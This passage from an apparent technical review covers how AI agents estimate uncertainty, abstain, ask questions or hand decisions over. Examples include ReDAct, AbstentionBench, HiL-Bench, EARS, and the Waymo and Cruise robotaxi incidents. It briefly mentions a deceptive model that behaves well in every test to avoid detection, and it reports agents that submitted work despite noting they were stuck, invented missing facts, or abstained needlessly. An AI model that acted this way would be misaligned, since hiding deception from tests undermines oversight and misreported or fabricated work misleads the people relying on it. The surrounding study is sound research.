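The result also depends on the model and the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished HotpotQA questions in 2.7 steps on average, so its step count had an AUROC of only 0.495, about chance. Its stated confidence was much too high but ranked runs reliably better than the step count did. In all four pairings of task and model, the agents were overconfident late in their runs. Qwen2.5-32B's confidence was 17 percentage points too low at step 1 and 32 points too high at step 6. Averaging over the whole run would hide much of this error, because the low and high values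 partly cancel.

### Passing uncertain actions to a larger model

Even if an agent can't predict whether a run will succeed, it may be able to get help with individual actions. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) built an agent that normally uses a small, cheap model but hands uncertain decisions to a large one. At each step, the small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. The software computes an uncertainty score from that action's token probabilities. If the score is above a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

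To choose an uncertainty score, the researchers had GPT-5.2 grade 2,411 steps that Qwen3-80B had taken in ALFWorld. Average token entropy in the proposed action had an AUROC of 0.71 for identifying bad steps. Scores that compared several sampled actions did worse, with 0.67 for semantic entropy and 0.55 for the number of distinct meanings. This may be because the agent chose from a list of commands, so the token probabilities directly gave the spread that sampling can only estimate. Uncertainty in the reasoning before the action was less useful than uncertainty in the action itself. Sampling is still the fallback for models whose token probabilities aren't available.

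GPT-5.2 mostly marked steps as bad for repetition or aimless wandering. These results therefore say little about detecting dangerous actions.

The researchers used 100 practice runs to set the threshold so that the small model would ask for help about five times per run. They then tested the system on 400 new ALFWorld tasks.

| System | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
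| Qwen3-80B, random steps passed to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Qwen3-80B, uncertain steps passed to GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

Handing about 15% of the steps to a stronger model matched GPT-5.2's performance for just over a third of the cost. Most of the improvement came from using the stronger model at all, since handing over random steps gained 8.7 of the 12.5 points. Choosing the steps by uncertainty added the other 3.8. A difference that size could be chance in a single comparison, but Piatrashyn and colleagues report that uncertainty beat random choice for every combination of models and tasks.

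The system didn't fully match the large model in MiniGrid, where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Qwen3-80B succeeded 85.5% of the time alone and 95.0% with help from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%.

In ALFWorld, most requests for help came late in a run, after the small model had already gone wrong. Late help can rescue a run that is stuck, but it can't prevent an irreversible mistake at the start. The late timing also suggests comparing the uncertainty score with a rule that calls the large model only after a fixed number of steps, which would be a tougher test than random handovers. If that rule did equally well, the score would mostly be tracking how many steps had passed.

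### Failures that vary from run to run

Hägele and colleagues found that the share of error due to variance rises as models reason longer or take more actions. Their experiments included software-fixing tasks from SWE-bench. For each attempt, they recorded which of the task's automatic tests the agent's code passed.

For a single test, the share is calculated as for a yes-or-no question. Dividing the variance, p(1 − p), by the error, 1 − p, gives p, the probability that the agent's code passes. The share is therefore 0% for a test that the agent never passes and 90% for one that it passes in nine attempts out of ten. For several tests, the share is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to tests the agent fails more often. Suppose a task has two tests and the agent passes half of them on average. The share is 0% if it always passes one and never the other, but 50% if it passes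 each in half of its attempts. In the second case, comparing attempts would reveal both weaknesses.

Harder tasks tend to take more actions, but difficulty wasn't the only reason for the rise. Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each task by whether they took more or fewer actions than the median. The longer attempts scored about as well, but a noticeably higher share of their failures were ones that another attempt might avoid. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which are all now well behind the best.

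Greater capability doesn't seem to remove this kind of error. When Qwen3 models answered easy general-knowledge questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. Variance also made up a larger share of the error with each additional step.

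An agent's consistent failures can still be harmful even when inconsistency accounts for a high share of its errors. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post, objects that the study largely assumes that models don't deliberately deceive. A deceptive model might behave well in every test run, so comparing those runs would not reveal the deception.

The larger practical problem for an agent is that it often can't use the variation between runs. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging many attempts is impractical for actions in the world, where an agent usually can't reset the situation and try again. It has to compare proposed actions, or attempts in a copy of the environment, before it acts, and this may miss errors that only appear in the real environment.

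## Deciding when disagreement is too high to act

Once an agent has compared its samples, models or runs, it still needs a rule for how much disagreement is too much. The same agreement score can be high enough to rename a file but far too low to delete one, because a mistaken deletion does much more harm.

### Comparing two costs

Suppose a wrong action costs L, abstaining costs c and a right action costs nothing. If the agent is wrong with probability p, acting costs pL on average, so it is the cheaper choice when pL < c, or p < c/L. C. Chow published this rule in 1970, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general version as a theorem. The proof is short. The total cost is a sum over cases, and each decision affects only its own term, so picking the cheaper option every time gives the lowest total. (This can fail for an agent whose actions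 change the cases it meets later.)

If a wrong invoice payment costs $100 to fix and a clerk can check an invoice for $2, an agent should pay without a check only when its chance of error is below 2%. For three of the four models Mehta tested, about 12% of answers were still wrong when three runs agreed. At that error rate, unchecked payments would lose $12 each on average, six times the cost of a check. If a wrong payment cost only $10 to fix, the limit would be 20% and the average loss would be $1.20, so requiring three runs to agree might be enough. Checking and not checking cost the same when a mistake costs about $17.

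Researchers often write the rule as a confidence threshold t. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) sets a penalty of 1 for abstaining and 1/(1 − t) for an error, so the limit on p is 1 − t. For the invoice agent, t is 98%. Ordinary accuracy tests give zero for either a wrong answer or no answer, which amounts to setting c equal to L. The limit is then 100%, so a model should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that such scoring is one reason language models produce confident falsehoods (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026).

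*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that an agent only needs to know which side of the limit p is on, not its exact value. Even that is difficult, because deep networks' probabilities are hard to estimate well and an agreement score isn't a probability of being right. The developer has to use data to find out how often answers with a given score are wrong.

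### Drawing a risk–coverage curve

Coverage is the share of cases the agent answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. To see the tradeoff between them, a developer ranks cases with known answers by agreement and accepts them one at a time, starting with the highest agreement. Here are ten invented cases.

| Rank | Agreement score | Answer | Coverage down to here | Selective risk |
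|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 95% | wrong | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | right | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 85% | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 80% | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 75% | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 70% | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 60% | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 50% | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk–coverage curve. A stricter threshold can increase risk. Here, cutting coverage from 70% to 20% raises the risk from 14% to 50%, because the second case is a stable error. The left end of a real curve, where a cautious agent has to work, is also the least reliable, because it depends on the fewest cases.

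The best point on the curve depends on the penalties for a mistake (L) and an abstention (c). With L = 10 and c = 2, accepting the top seven cases gives a total penalty of 16 (one mistake and three abstentions), compared with 20 for abstaining on everything and 40 for acting on everything. With L = 100, accepting seven gives 106. Accepting only the top case gives 18, slightly less than abstaining on everything, but one correct answer is too little evidence for setting a policy.

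Selective risk is an average, whereas Chow's rule applies to each case. Suppose an agent accepts 100 invoices with a 0.1% chance of error and 20 with a 10% chance. Its selective risk is 1.75%, which is under a 2% limit. But each of the 20 riskier invoices has an expected loss of $10, and the clerk would have checked it for $2. The error rate among the accepted cases nearest the threshold is therefore worth checking, as well as the rate across all accepted cases.

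### Why AUROC isn't enough

AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a right and a wrong answer, so a score can have a high AUROC by catching the easy errors. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices and gets 200 wrong. Score A ranks 180 of the wrong answers below every right one, but gives the other 20 full agreement, the same as 200 of the right answers. Score B puts 300 right answers at the top and ranks the other 700 answers in random order.

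| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Lowest selective risk at any threshold | 2.4% | 0% |
| Lowest total cost with L = 100 and c = 2 | 2,000, by never acting | 1,400, by acting on 300 cases |

Score A ranks cases much better but is useless for this job. Its risk is lowest when 820 cases are accepted, and tightening the threshold to full agreement raises the risk to 9.1%. Phillips and colleagues found a similar lower limit on risk with semantic entropy. At L = 10, score A would be a much better choice, so picking an uncertainty score makes little sense before knowing how bad a mistake would be.

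### Setting a threshold on held-out cases

A developer should set the threshold using held-out cases, which have known answers and played no part in building or tuning the system. If few of these cases are accepted, their raw error rate will be too optimistic. To support a 2% limit on the error rate with 95% confidence, the developer needs 149 accepted cases with no errors, or 236 with one. Trying many thresholds on the same cases and keeping the best invalidates this calculation, because one of them may look good by luck. The developer can check the chosen threshold on a second batch of held-out cases.

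Conformal methods build the allowance for luck into the threshold itself. In one version, the developer has n held-out cases and picks the most lenient threshold for which

(wrong answers accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 cases and α = 2%, the threshold may accept up to 19 wrong answers. A new case then has at most a 2% chance of being both accepted and wrong, provided it is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 cases are equally likely. The proof resembles the one for STAC's false alarms. If someone who knew all 1,000 answers picked the most lenient threshold that accepts at most 20 errors, the new case would have at most a 20 in 1,000 chance of being one of those errors. The real threshold is never more lenient than this one, because the formula adds 1 to the error count, as if the new case were an accepted error.

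The promise limits errors as a share of all cases, including those the agent doesn't accept. If the agent accepts only half of its cases, 4% of the accepted ones could be wrong, which is twice the invoice agent's limit.

The guarantee is also an average, so it is a poor guide to the risk in any one case. Suppose 90% of the invoices are domestic and 10% are foreign, and the agent pays wrongly on 0.5% of the domestic ones and 15.5% of the foreign ones. The average error rate is 2%. If the company expands abroad and half of its invoices become foreign, the average rises to 8%, even though the software hasn't changed and the agent is no worse at either kind. The guarantee no longer holds because the new cases aren't exchangeable with the old ones. Steps within one run aren't exchangeable either, so for agents it is safer to count each whole task as one case.

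*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives an example of a threshold that did not transfer well to different questions. Small open models judged whether their own answers were right, and Moon used labeled questions to turn those judgments into probabilities. Software outside the model then applied the threshold to the probabilities. At a threshold of 50%, this method clearly beat telling the model to answer or say "I abstain" when the labeled questions came from the same set as the test questions. At a threshold of 75%, it did worse than that instruction when the labeled questions came from TriviaQA and the test questions came from PopQA, another set of factual questions.

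A developer can watch for such changes by tracking how often the agent abstains and by having people check a random sample of the cases it accepts. The sample matters more because a new kind of stable error doesn't change the abstention rate.

### Handing over where the helper does better

Chow's rule treats the cost of abstaining as fixed. If the agent hands the decision to a person or a stronger model, the helper can be wrong too. Learning to defer takes this into account. Let m(x) be the model's chance of error on case x, h(x) the helper's, and r(x) the decision, which is 1 for handing over and 0 for keeping the case. The aim is to choose r to minimize the average of

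(1 − r(x)) · L · m(x) + r(x) · (L · h(x) + c).

The best rule is to hand over when m(x) − h(x) > c/L. If the helper never makes mistakes, this is Chow's rule again.

The difference matters when a case is hard for everyone. Suppose an agent reads addresses on parcels that must all go out today, and a clerk can help. A misdirected parcel costs 100 and the clerk's time costs 2.

| Address | Model wrong | Clerk wrong | Cost of keeping it | Cost of handing it over |
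|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged by rain | 40% | 45% | 40 | 47 |
| Clear, on a street the city has renumbered | 10% | 1% | 10 | 3 |
| Clear and ordinary | 1% | 1% | 1 | 3 |

If the clerk has time for only one parcel, a rule based on the model's uncertainty would select the smudged one, for a total cost of 58. Selecting the parcel with the renumbered address would reduce the total to 44, but the model may well misread that address the same way every time.

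To learn such a rule, a developer needs to know how the helper does on both ordinary and hard cases. If the clerk sees only parcels the model was unsure about, the records won't show which of the model's confident mistakes the clerk would have caught. The ReDAct agent used only the small model's uncertainty and did not estimate where GPT-5.2 would do better.

A model's stated reason for abstaining can also indicate where to turn for help. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Shopify assistant in which a coordinating model passes merchants' requests to smaller specialist models. The researchers trained the specialists to decline with one of four reasons: the request is ambiguous, it lacks information, it needs a function the specialist doesn't have, or it belongs to a different specialist. The share of responses that passed their checks rose from 68.5% to 78.9%.

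### How well models abstain unaided

Models don't reliably decline to answer when they should, which makes it harder to decide when to act. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others contain a false premise or have no known answer. The models' success at declining ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another, and larger models were hardly better than small ones.

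Training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were trained from, even in mathematics and science. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing missing information. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped, without causing many needless abstentions. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and the model used to identify abstentions was right only 88% of the time.

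*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in six newer pairs of open models. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to detect that information was missing, but kept going. Training that penalized the extra reasoning improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter. People did better than the models without this training, but the comparison somewhat favors people because they saw examples first and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to decline in their own words.

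Telling a model the penalty for a mistake doesn't reliably help. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would get one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100 points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 99% confidence, yet the models almost never abstained. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the researchers then used software to abstain for each model whenever its stated confidence was below the correct threshold. With penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09, and all ten models' scores improved.

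But all of those improved scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The right rule loses points when the probabilities it uses are wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, gave an average confidence of 89%, far above its accuracy.

Moon's experiments show why a high abstention rate can be misleading. In models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the offered phrase rather than the threshold. Moon reports that the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they too scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

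There is better evidence that models use some internal form of confidence when they abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. The earlier confidence was a far better predictor of which questions GPT-4o would decline than the questions' difficulty was.

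To test for cause and effect, the researchers compared Gemma 3 27B's internal activity on questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with its activity on questions where the preference was slight. On 500 new questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without intervention. Adding the difference to its activity cut abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. Because the comparison depended partly on the model's preference for abstaining, the difference may partly reflect a readiness to abstain rather than confidence in the answer.

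Abstention was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Gemma's accuracy was 59.2% when it answered a third of the questions and 53.7% when it answered 93% of them. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of its questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. It answered 13.4% of all the questions wrongly, compared with about 16% if it had declined the same number at random. The prompt probably encouraged needless abstention, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

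Training can improve on this. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, rewarded a model with 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value f in between for a safe fallback, such as "I don't know". Answering then pays when the chance of success is above f. Ordinary reinforcement learning often ended with a model that always fell back, because a model that hardly ever tries gets almost no signal that trying could pay. The researchers instead maximized

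(1 − f) · log P(success) + f · log P(no error),

where the first logarithm drops steeply as success becomes rare, which keeps pushing the model to try. On AIME problems, a 4-billion-parameter model told to be careful (f = 0.8) made errors 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% when told always to attempt an answer. It solved only 3.1 percentage points fewer problems.

That is a large reduction, but the model can't have solved more than about 18% of the problems, so at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong. A value of 0.8 allows at most a 20% chance of error on any answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such scoring rules give a model an incentive but don't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of success.

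### When abstentions fall on the same people

A single threshold can treat groups of people very differently. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 benefit applications, 100 of them in a dialect that was rare in its training data, and refers any case with agreement below the threshold to an official.

| | Common dialect | Rare dialect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy if the agent decides every case | 90% | 70% | 88% |
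| Share passed to an official | 10% | 40% | 13% |
| Accuracy on the cases it still decides | 96% | 67% | 94% |

Overall accuracy rises by six points, but speakers of the rare dialect are four times as likely to have to wait for an official, and those who don't wait get slightly worse decisions than before. The threshold removes a larger share of the agent's right answers on their applications than of its wrong ones, because the right answers are unstable while many of the errors are stable. The accuracy gap between these speakers and other applicants grows from 20 points to about 30.

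Uneven abstention can be fair. If officials decide quickly and well, the people whose cases reach them may be better off, and an agent that never abstained would make more mistakes in their cases. The cost c is then small for those applicants, but it is large if the official has a three-month backlog. A developer who sets c to the price of an official's time leaves out the applicant's wait.

A developer can find such gaps only by drawing a separate risk–coverage curve for each group, which is difficult when a group is small. Showing that a group's error rate is below 2% takes at least 149 accepted cases from that group, and in this example the agent would accept only 60 rare-dialect applications for every thousand applications it receives.

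## Choosing the cautious action

When disagreement is too high for an agent to act on its judgment, it still has to choose what to do. Suppose a user tells a shop's agent to "cancel Anna's order", two customers named Anna have open orders, and the agent's samples split between them. The agent has at least six cautious options, listed here roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Action | In this case | Helps if |
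|---|---|---|
| Gather another observation | Look up which Anna wrote to the shop today | The missing fact is on record |
| Ask a question | "Anna Berg or Anna Lund?" | The user knows the answer |
| Take a reversible step | Put both orders on hold | Undoing the step costs little |
| Slow down | Announce the cancellation an hour ahead | Someone could spot a mistake in time |
| Hand over | Pass the request to a clerk | The clerk is more likely to get it right |
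| Stop | Cancel nothing and explain why | Doing nothing is harmless |

The ranking depends on the situation. If the user is asleep, waiting for an answer could delay the work by eight hours, and putting both orders on hold would be less disruptive.

### Matching the action to the cause

The best option also depends on why the answers vary, which an agent can partly test. It can add one reading of the request to the prompt, such as "the user means Anna Berg", and sample again, then repeat this with the other reading. If the answers are consistent within each reading, the request was ambiguous and the agent should ask the user. If they still vary, the agent can look up the relevant records and sample again; agreement now suggests that a fact was missing. If the answers vary with both the reading and the facts fixed, the cause may be sampling noise, and a vote over more samples would give a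 steadier answer. That answer can still be wrong, so a high-stakes case should go to someone else. If the options are equally good, the agent can pick one and keep to it.

Without help, models aren't good at identifying why they are uncertain. Xie and colleagues cite a benchmark, ConfuseBench, on which language models struggled to do this.

The risk of failure doesn't determine the right action either. Lin and colleagues describe two runs that are equally likely to fail, where a quick question could fix one but nothing could fix the other. An agent that ranks runs by risk would treat them alike. It would do better to estimate how much each action would improve the outcome. That improvement tends to be largest before the agent has done anything irreversible.

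### What a question is worth

Suppose a user tells an agent to "get rid of the old customer files". The agent estimates a 60% chance that the user wants them deleted and a 40% chance that the user wants them archived. Deletion is irreversible, and losing files the user wanted to keep would cost $100. Archiving files the user wanted deleted would cost $5, because someone would have to delete them later.

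| Action | User wants deletion (60%) | User wants an archive (40%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | $0 | $100 | $40 |
| Archive | $5 | $0 | $3 |
| Leave the files alone | $10 | $10 | $10 |

If the agent doesn't ask the user, it should archive the files, even though deletion is the more likely reading. A majority vote over readings would have picked deletion, the most expensive action. A reliable answer from the user would reduce the cost from $3 to zero, so asking is worthwhile if it costs less than $3 in the user's time and patience.

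Asking is less valuable when the agent has a cheap reversible option, such as archiving files. If it couldn't archive them, its best choice without asking would be to leave them alone, which costs $10. With an answer, it would delete them in 60% of cases at no cost and leave them alone in the other 40%, for an average cost of $4, so the question would be worth $6.

The agent may also misunderstand the reply. If it misunderstands 10% of replies, a reply that seems to mean "delete" still leaves a 7% chance that the user wants the files kept. Deleting would then cost $6.90 on average and archiving $4.66, so the agent should archive whatever the user seems to say, and the question is worth nothing. If the agent misunderstands only 5% of replies, the question is worth 85 cents.

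Lin and colleagues describe a common rule, which is to choose the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most and ask it if the reduction exceeds the penalty for asking. Used on its own, this rule doesn't account for the stakes. A 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits whether the choice is between deleting and archiving or between two fonts. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) instead models people's clarifying questions with expected regret, which is how much worse one does, on average, by acting now than by acting with full knowledge. In the example with all three actions, the expected regret of archiving is the same $3.

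### Coding agents that ask or assume

Agents often fail to ask even when they have no other way to get the information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five deliberate gaps. One task was to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, with no definition of "quick". The agents could ask a simulated colleague who knew the missing details. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, both when it was given all the details and when it had to ask for them.

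| Model | Database tasks, details supplied | Database tasks, had to ask | Gaps asked about | Coding tasks, details supplied | Coding tasks, had to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |

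The fall in solved tasks understates how well the models ask questions, because an agent had practically no chance of solving a task unless it filled every gap. An agent that asks about each of four gaps 61% of the time would ask about all four in 14% of attempts, if the chances were independent. The simulated colleague also knew only about the planned gaps and called every other question irrelevant, including sensible ones.

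Even so, the models asked about too few gaps. Some failed to act on doubts they had noticed, much like the reasoning models in *AbstentionBench*. In 45% of what the researchers classed as Claude Opus 4.6's alignment failures, the model wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

An agent has to keep checking whether it needs to ask, rather than asking everything at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in a database task when it had access to the database, and 11% when it had only the task description, because most of the gaps became apparent only during the work.

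Training can improve the questions a model asks. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model with 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and training on coding tasks improved its questions on database tasks. Newer models also do better. Scale Labs gives Muse Wonder 1.0 a score of 79.7 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3 on its leaderboard for the benchmark, whereas none of the four earlier models exceeded 62% on any of the original measures of asking.

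Another approach is to separate deciding whether to ask for clarification from doing the work. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports that a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 69.4% of incompletely described software issues when it split detecting missing information from coding, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model rate its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request separately. The prompt has the model judge whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option, which distinguishes a harmless choice from a missing instruction. It also tells the model to ask for clarification if its uncertainty about the request reaches a threshold. The small models that Moon tested barely responded to stated thresholds, so it would be safer to have software compare the uncertainty rating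 with the threshold.

An agent can ask a good question and still use the answer poorly. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had six models interview simulated users about 341 games, apps and websites and write the requirements. The interviews consistently improved the requirements and the resulting code, but the models that asked the most effective questions didn't always write the best requirements. Conversations with vague users were long and yielded little. In later rounds, new information often came from users who had changed their minds, so an answer can also go out of date. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tested nine frontier models on real freelance jobs, similarly found that clarification closed only part of the gap between incomplete and complete requirements.

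### Sub-agents that explain why they abstain

In EARS, the Shopify system that Xie and colleagues built, the coordinating model takes a different next step for each of the four reasons for declining.

| Merchant's request | Reason for declining | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Find customers who might buy shoes wholesale | Ambiguous | Ask what would indicate wholesale interest |
| Find buyers of French horns, trombones or trumpets | Missing information | Ask which products the merchant means |
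| Find male customers aged 30 to 50 | Missing function | Explain that age and gender filters don't exist, and suggest others |
| Find people who visited several times but never bought | Wrong specialist | Send the request to the specialist that can tag those visitors |

Before this training, the specialist invented a filter for each request. The coordinator then told the merchant who wanted men aged 30 to 50 that no such customers existed, even though the software couldn't search by age or gender. A bare refusal would have prevented that false statement but left the coordinator to guess what to do next.

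The question about brass instruments looks unnecessary, since the merchant had named the products. Asking a question takes an agent little effort, but answering it can take a person more.

Describing the four reasons in the prompt raised the share of acceptable responses by only two percentage points, so most of the ten-point gain came from training. Nearly all of the gain was in the specialist that selects groups of customers, where about 24% of requests called for abstention. The specialist for business statistics didn't improve, and fewer than 2% of its requests called for abstention. When experts reviewed 2,000 real requests, they agreed with 93% of the trained specialists' abstentions, but the specialists had abstained in only 70% of the cases where they should have.

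Running a separate model to check every request would have cost about $90,000 a month for ten million requests. The training cost $3,293 once.

### Help from a mentor

All these agents ask because something seems unclear, but an agent that has learned the wrong goal may find nothing unclear. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, a video game where an agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it.

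The agent could hand individual moves to a mentor, a second agent trained with the coin in varying places. The first agent asked for help when its probabilities over possible moves were too spread out, according to one of five measures. Asking for help improved its results with all five measures. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in an unexpected place.

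Asking the mentor for help at random moments worked significantly better than asking based on any of the five measures, with the same number of requests. It also worked about as well as using a detector trained to recognize unusual situations. The random requests were spread throughout the level, so the mentor often took over before the agent reached the coin.

The researchers then trained two controllers on the altered levels to decide when the mentor should act. One received the game's image and called the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the agent's internal state and called the mentor 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to call the mentor near ledges, where the coin often was. The agent's internal state apparently held no information about the coin, so no measure based on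 it could have given a warning when the coin appeared.

CoinRun is a simple game, and the agent was far less capable than a modern language model. The example still shows why the guarantees for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent depend on the true world-model being among its candidates, since the CoinRun agent had no representation of the goal it was supposed to pursue. In ReDAct, where the small model had the right goal but made mistakes, handing over uncertain steps worked better than handing over random ones. A developer who can't be sure the goal is right should probably schedule some reviews at fixed points, such as before every irreversible action, however confident the agent is.

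### When many agents stop at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that the planned move is safe. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up, and cars waiting for a reply added to the traffic jams.

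The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 of the cars entered the affected area and stopped 1,593 times there, and that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. One city employee who called the company's emergency hotline was on hold for 53 minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that people had to retrieve stalled cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

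Each request for confirmation may have been reasonable for the car that made it, but one cause made hundreds of cars uncertain on the same evening. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, who each answer one request a minute. If each car normally asks once every two hours, about seven requests arrive per minute and the assistants are mostly idle. In a blackout, each car might ask after every 20 minutes of driving, which would at first produce 40 requests per minute, twice what the assistants can handle. The queue would stop growing only when half the fleet was standing still, and cars would then wait an average of 20 minutes for an answer.

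The penalty for abstaining, which Chow's rule takes as given, therefore rises with the number of other agents that abstain. Testing one car at a time wouldn't reveal this. Stanford CIS also points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to fix if remote assistants treat each car separately. In Fortune (2025), the vehicle-safety expert Philip Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

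When the queue gets long, it is better to reduce the number of agents that need help, for example by accepting no new trips past a set limit. Lowering the standard for acting instead would be dangerous. Waymo eventually paused its service and had the cars pull over and return to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving them information about regional outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. One shared observation can replace thousands of separate questions, but if it is wrong, the whole fleet may make the same mistake.

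### A fallback chosen on a wrong reading

A fallback action prepared for cases too uncertain for the normal plan can itself cause injury. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the next seconds from reports Cruise commissioned. The taxi tracked her only intermittently and last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

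Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the taxi's software could either pull over or stay still after a collision, depending on what kind of collision it detected. It wrongly classified this one as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over.

| Fallback | If another car hit the side | If a person is under the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over | Clears the lane | Drags the person |
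| Stay still | Blocks the lane | Avoids dragging the person |

Pulling over is slightly better than staying stopped under one reading and terrible under the other. The software had just lost track of a pedestrian directly in front of the car, so it had little basis for ruling out the second reading. A fallback should be tolerable under every reading the recent evidence allows, much as a pessimistic agent compares plans by their worst plausible case. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed permission from remote staff before it moved again. The staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over by then.

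One precaution that didn't depend on the label did work. Although the taxi had lost track of the pedestrian, it detected that something occupied the road ahead and braked on the assumption that it might be a person. (Uber's car had delayed its braking in a similar situation.)

Pulling over caused harm in the Cruise crash, but so did standing still in the road in the Waymo outage. The industry calls the state a car should reach after a failure a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop, which may not carry the least risk. Braking can be dangerous too. Smart Cities Dive reports that Cruise later recalled software in 1,194 cars because they might brake unexpectedly when a cyclist or vehicle approached from behind, making a collision more likely.

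### Too cautious to move

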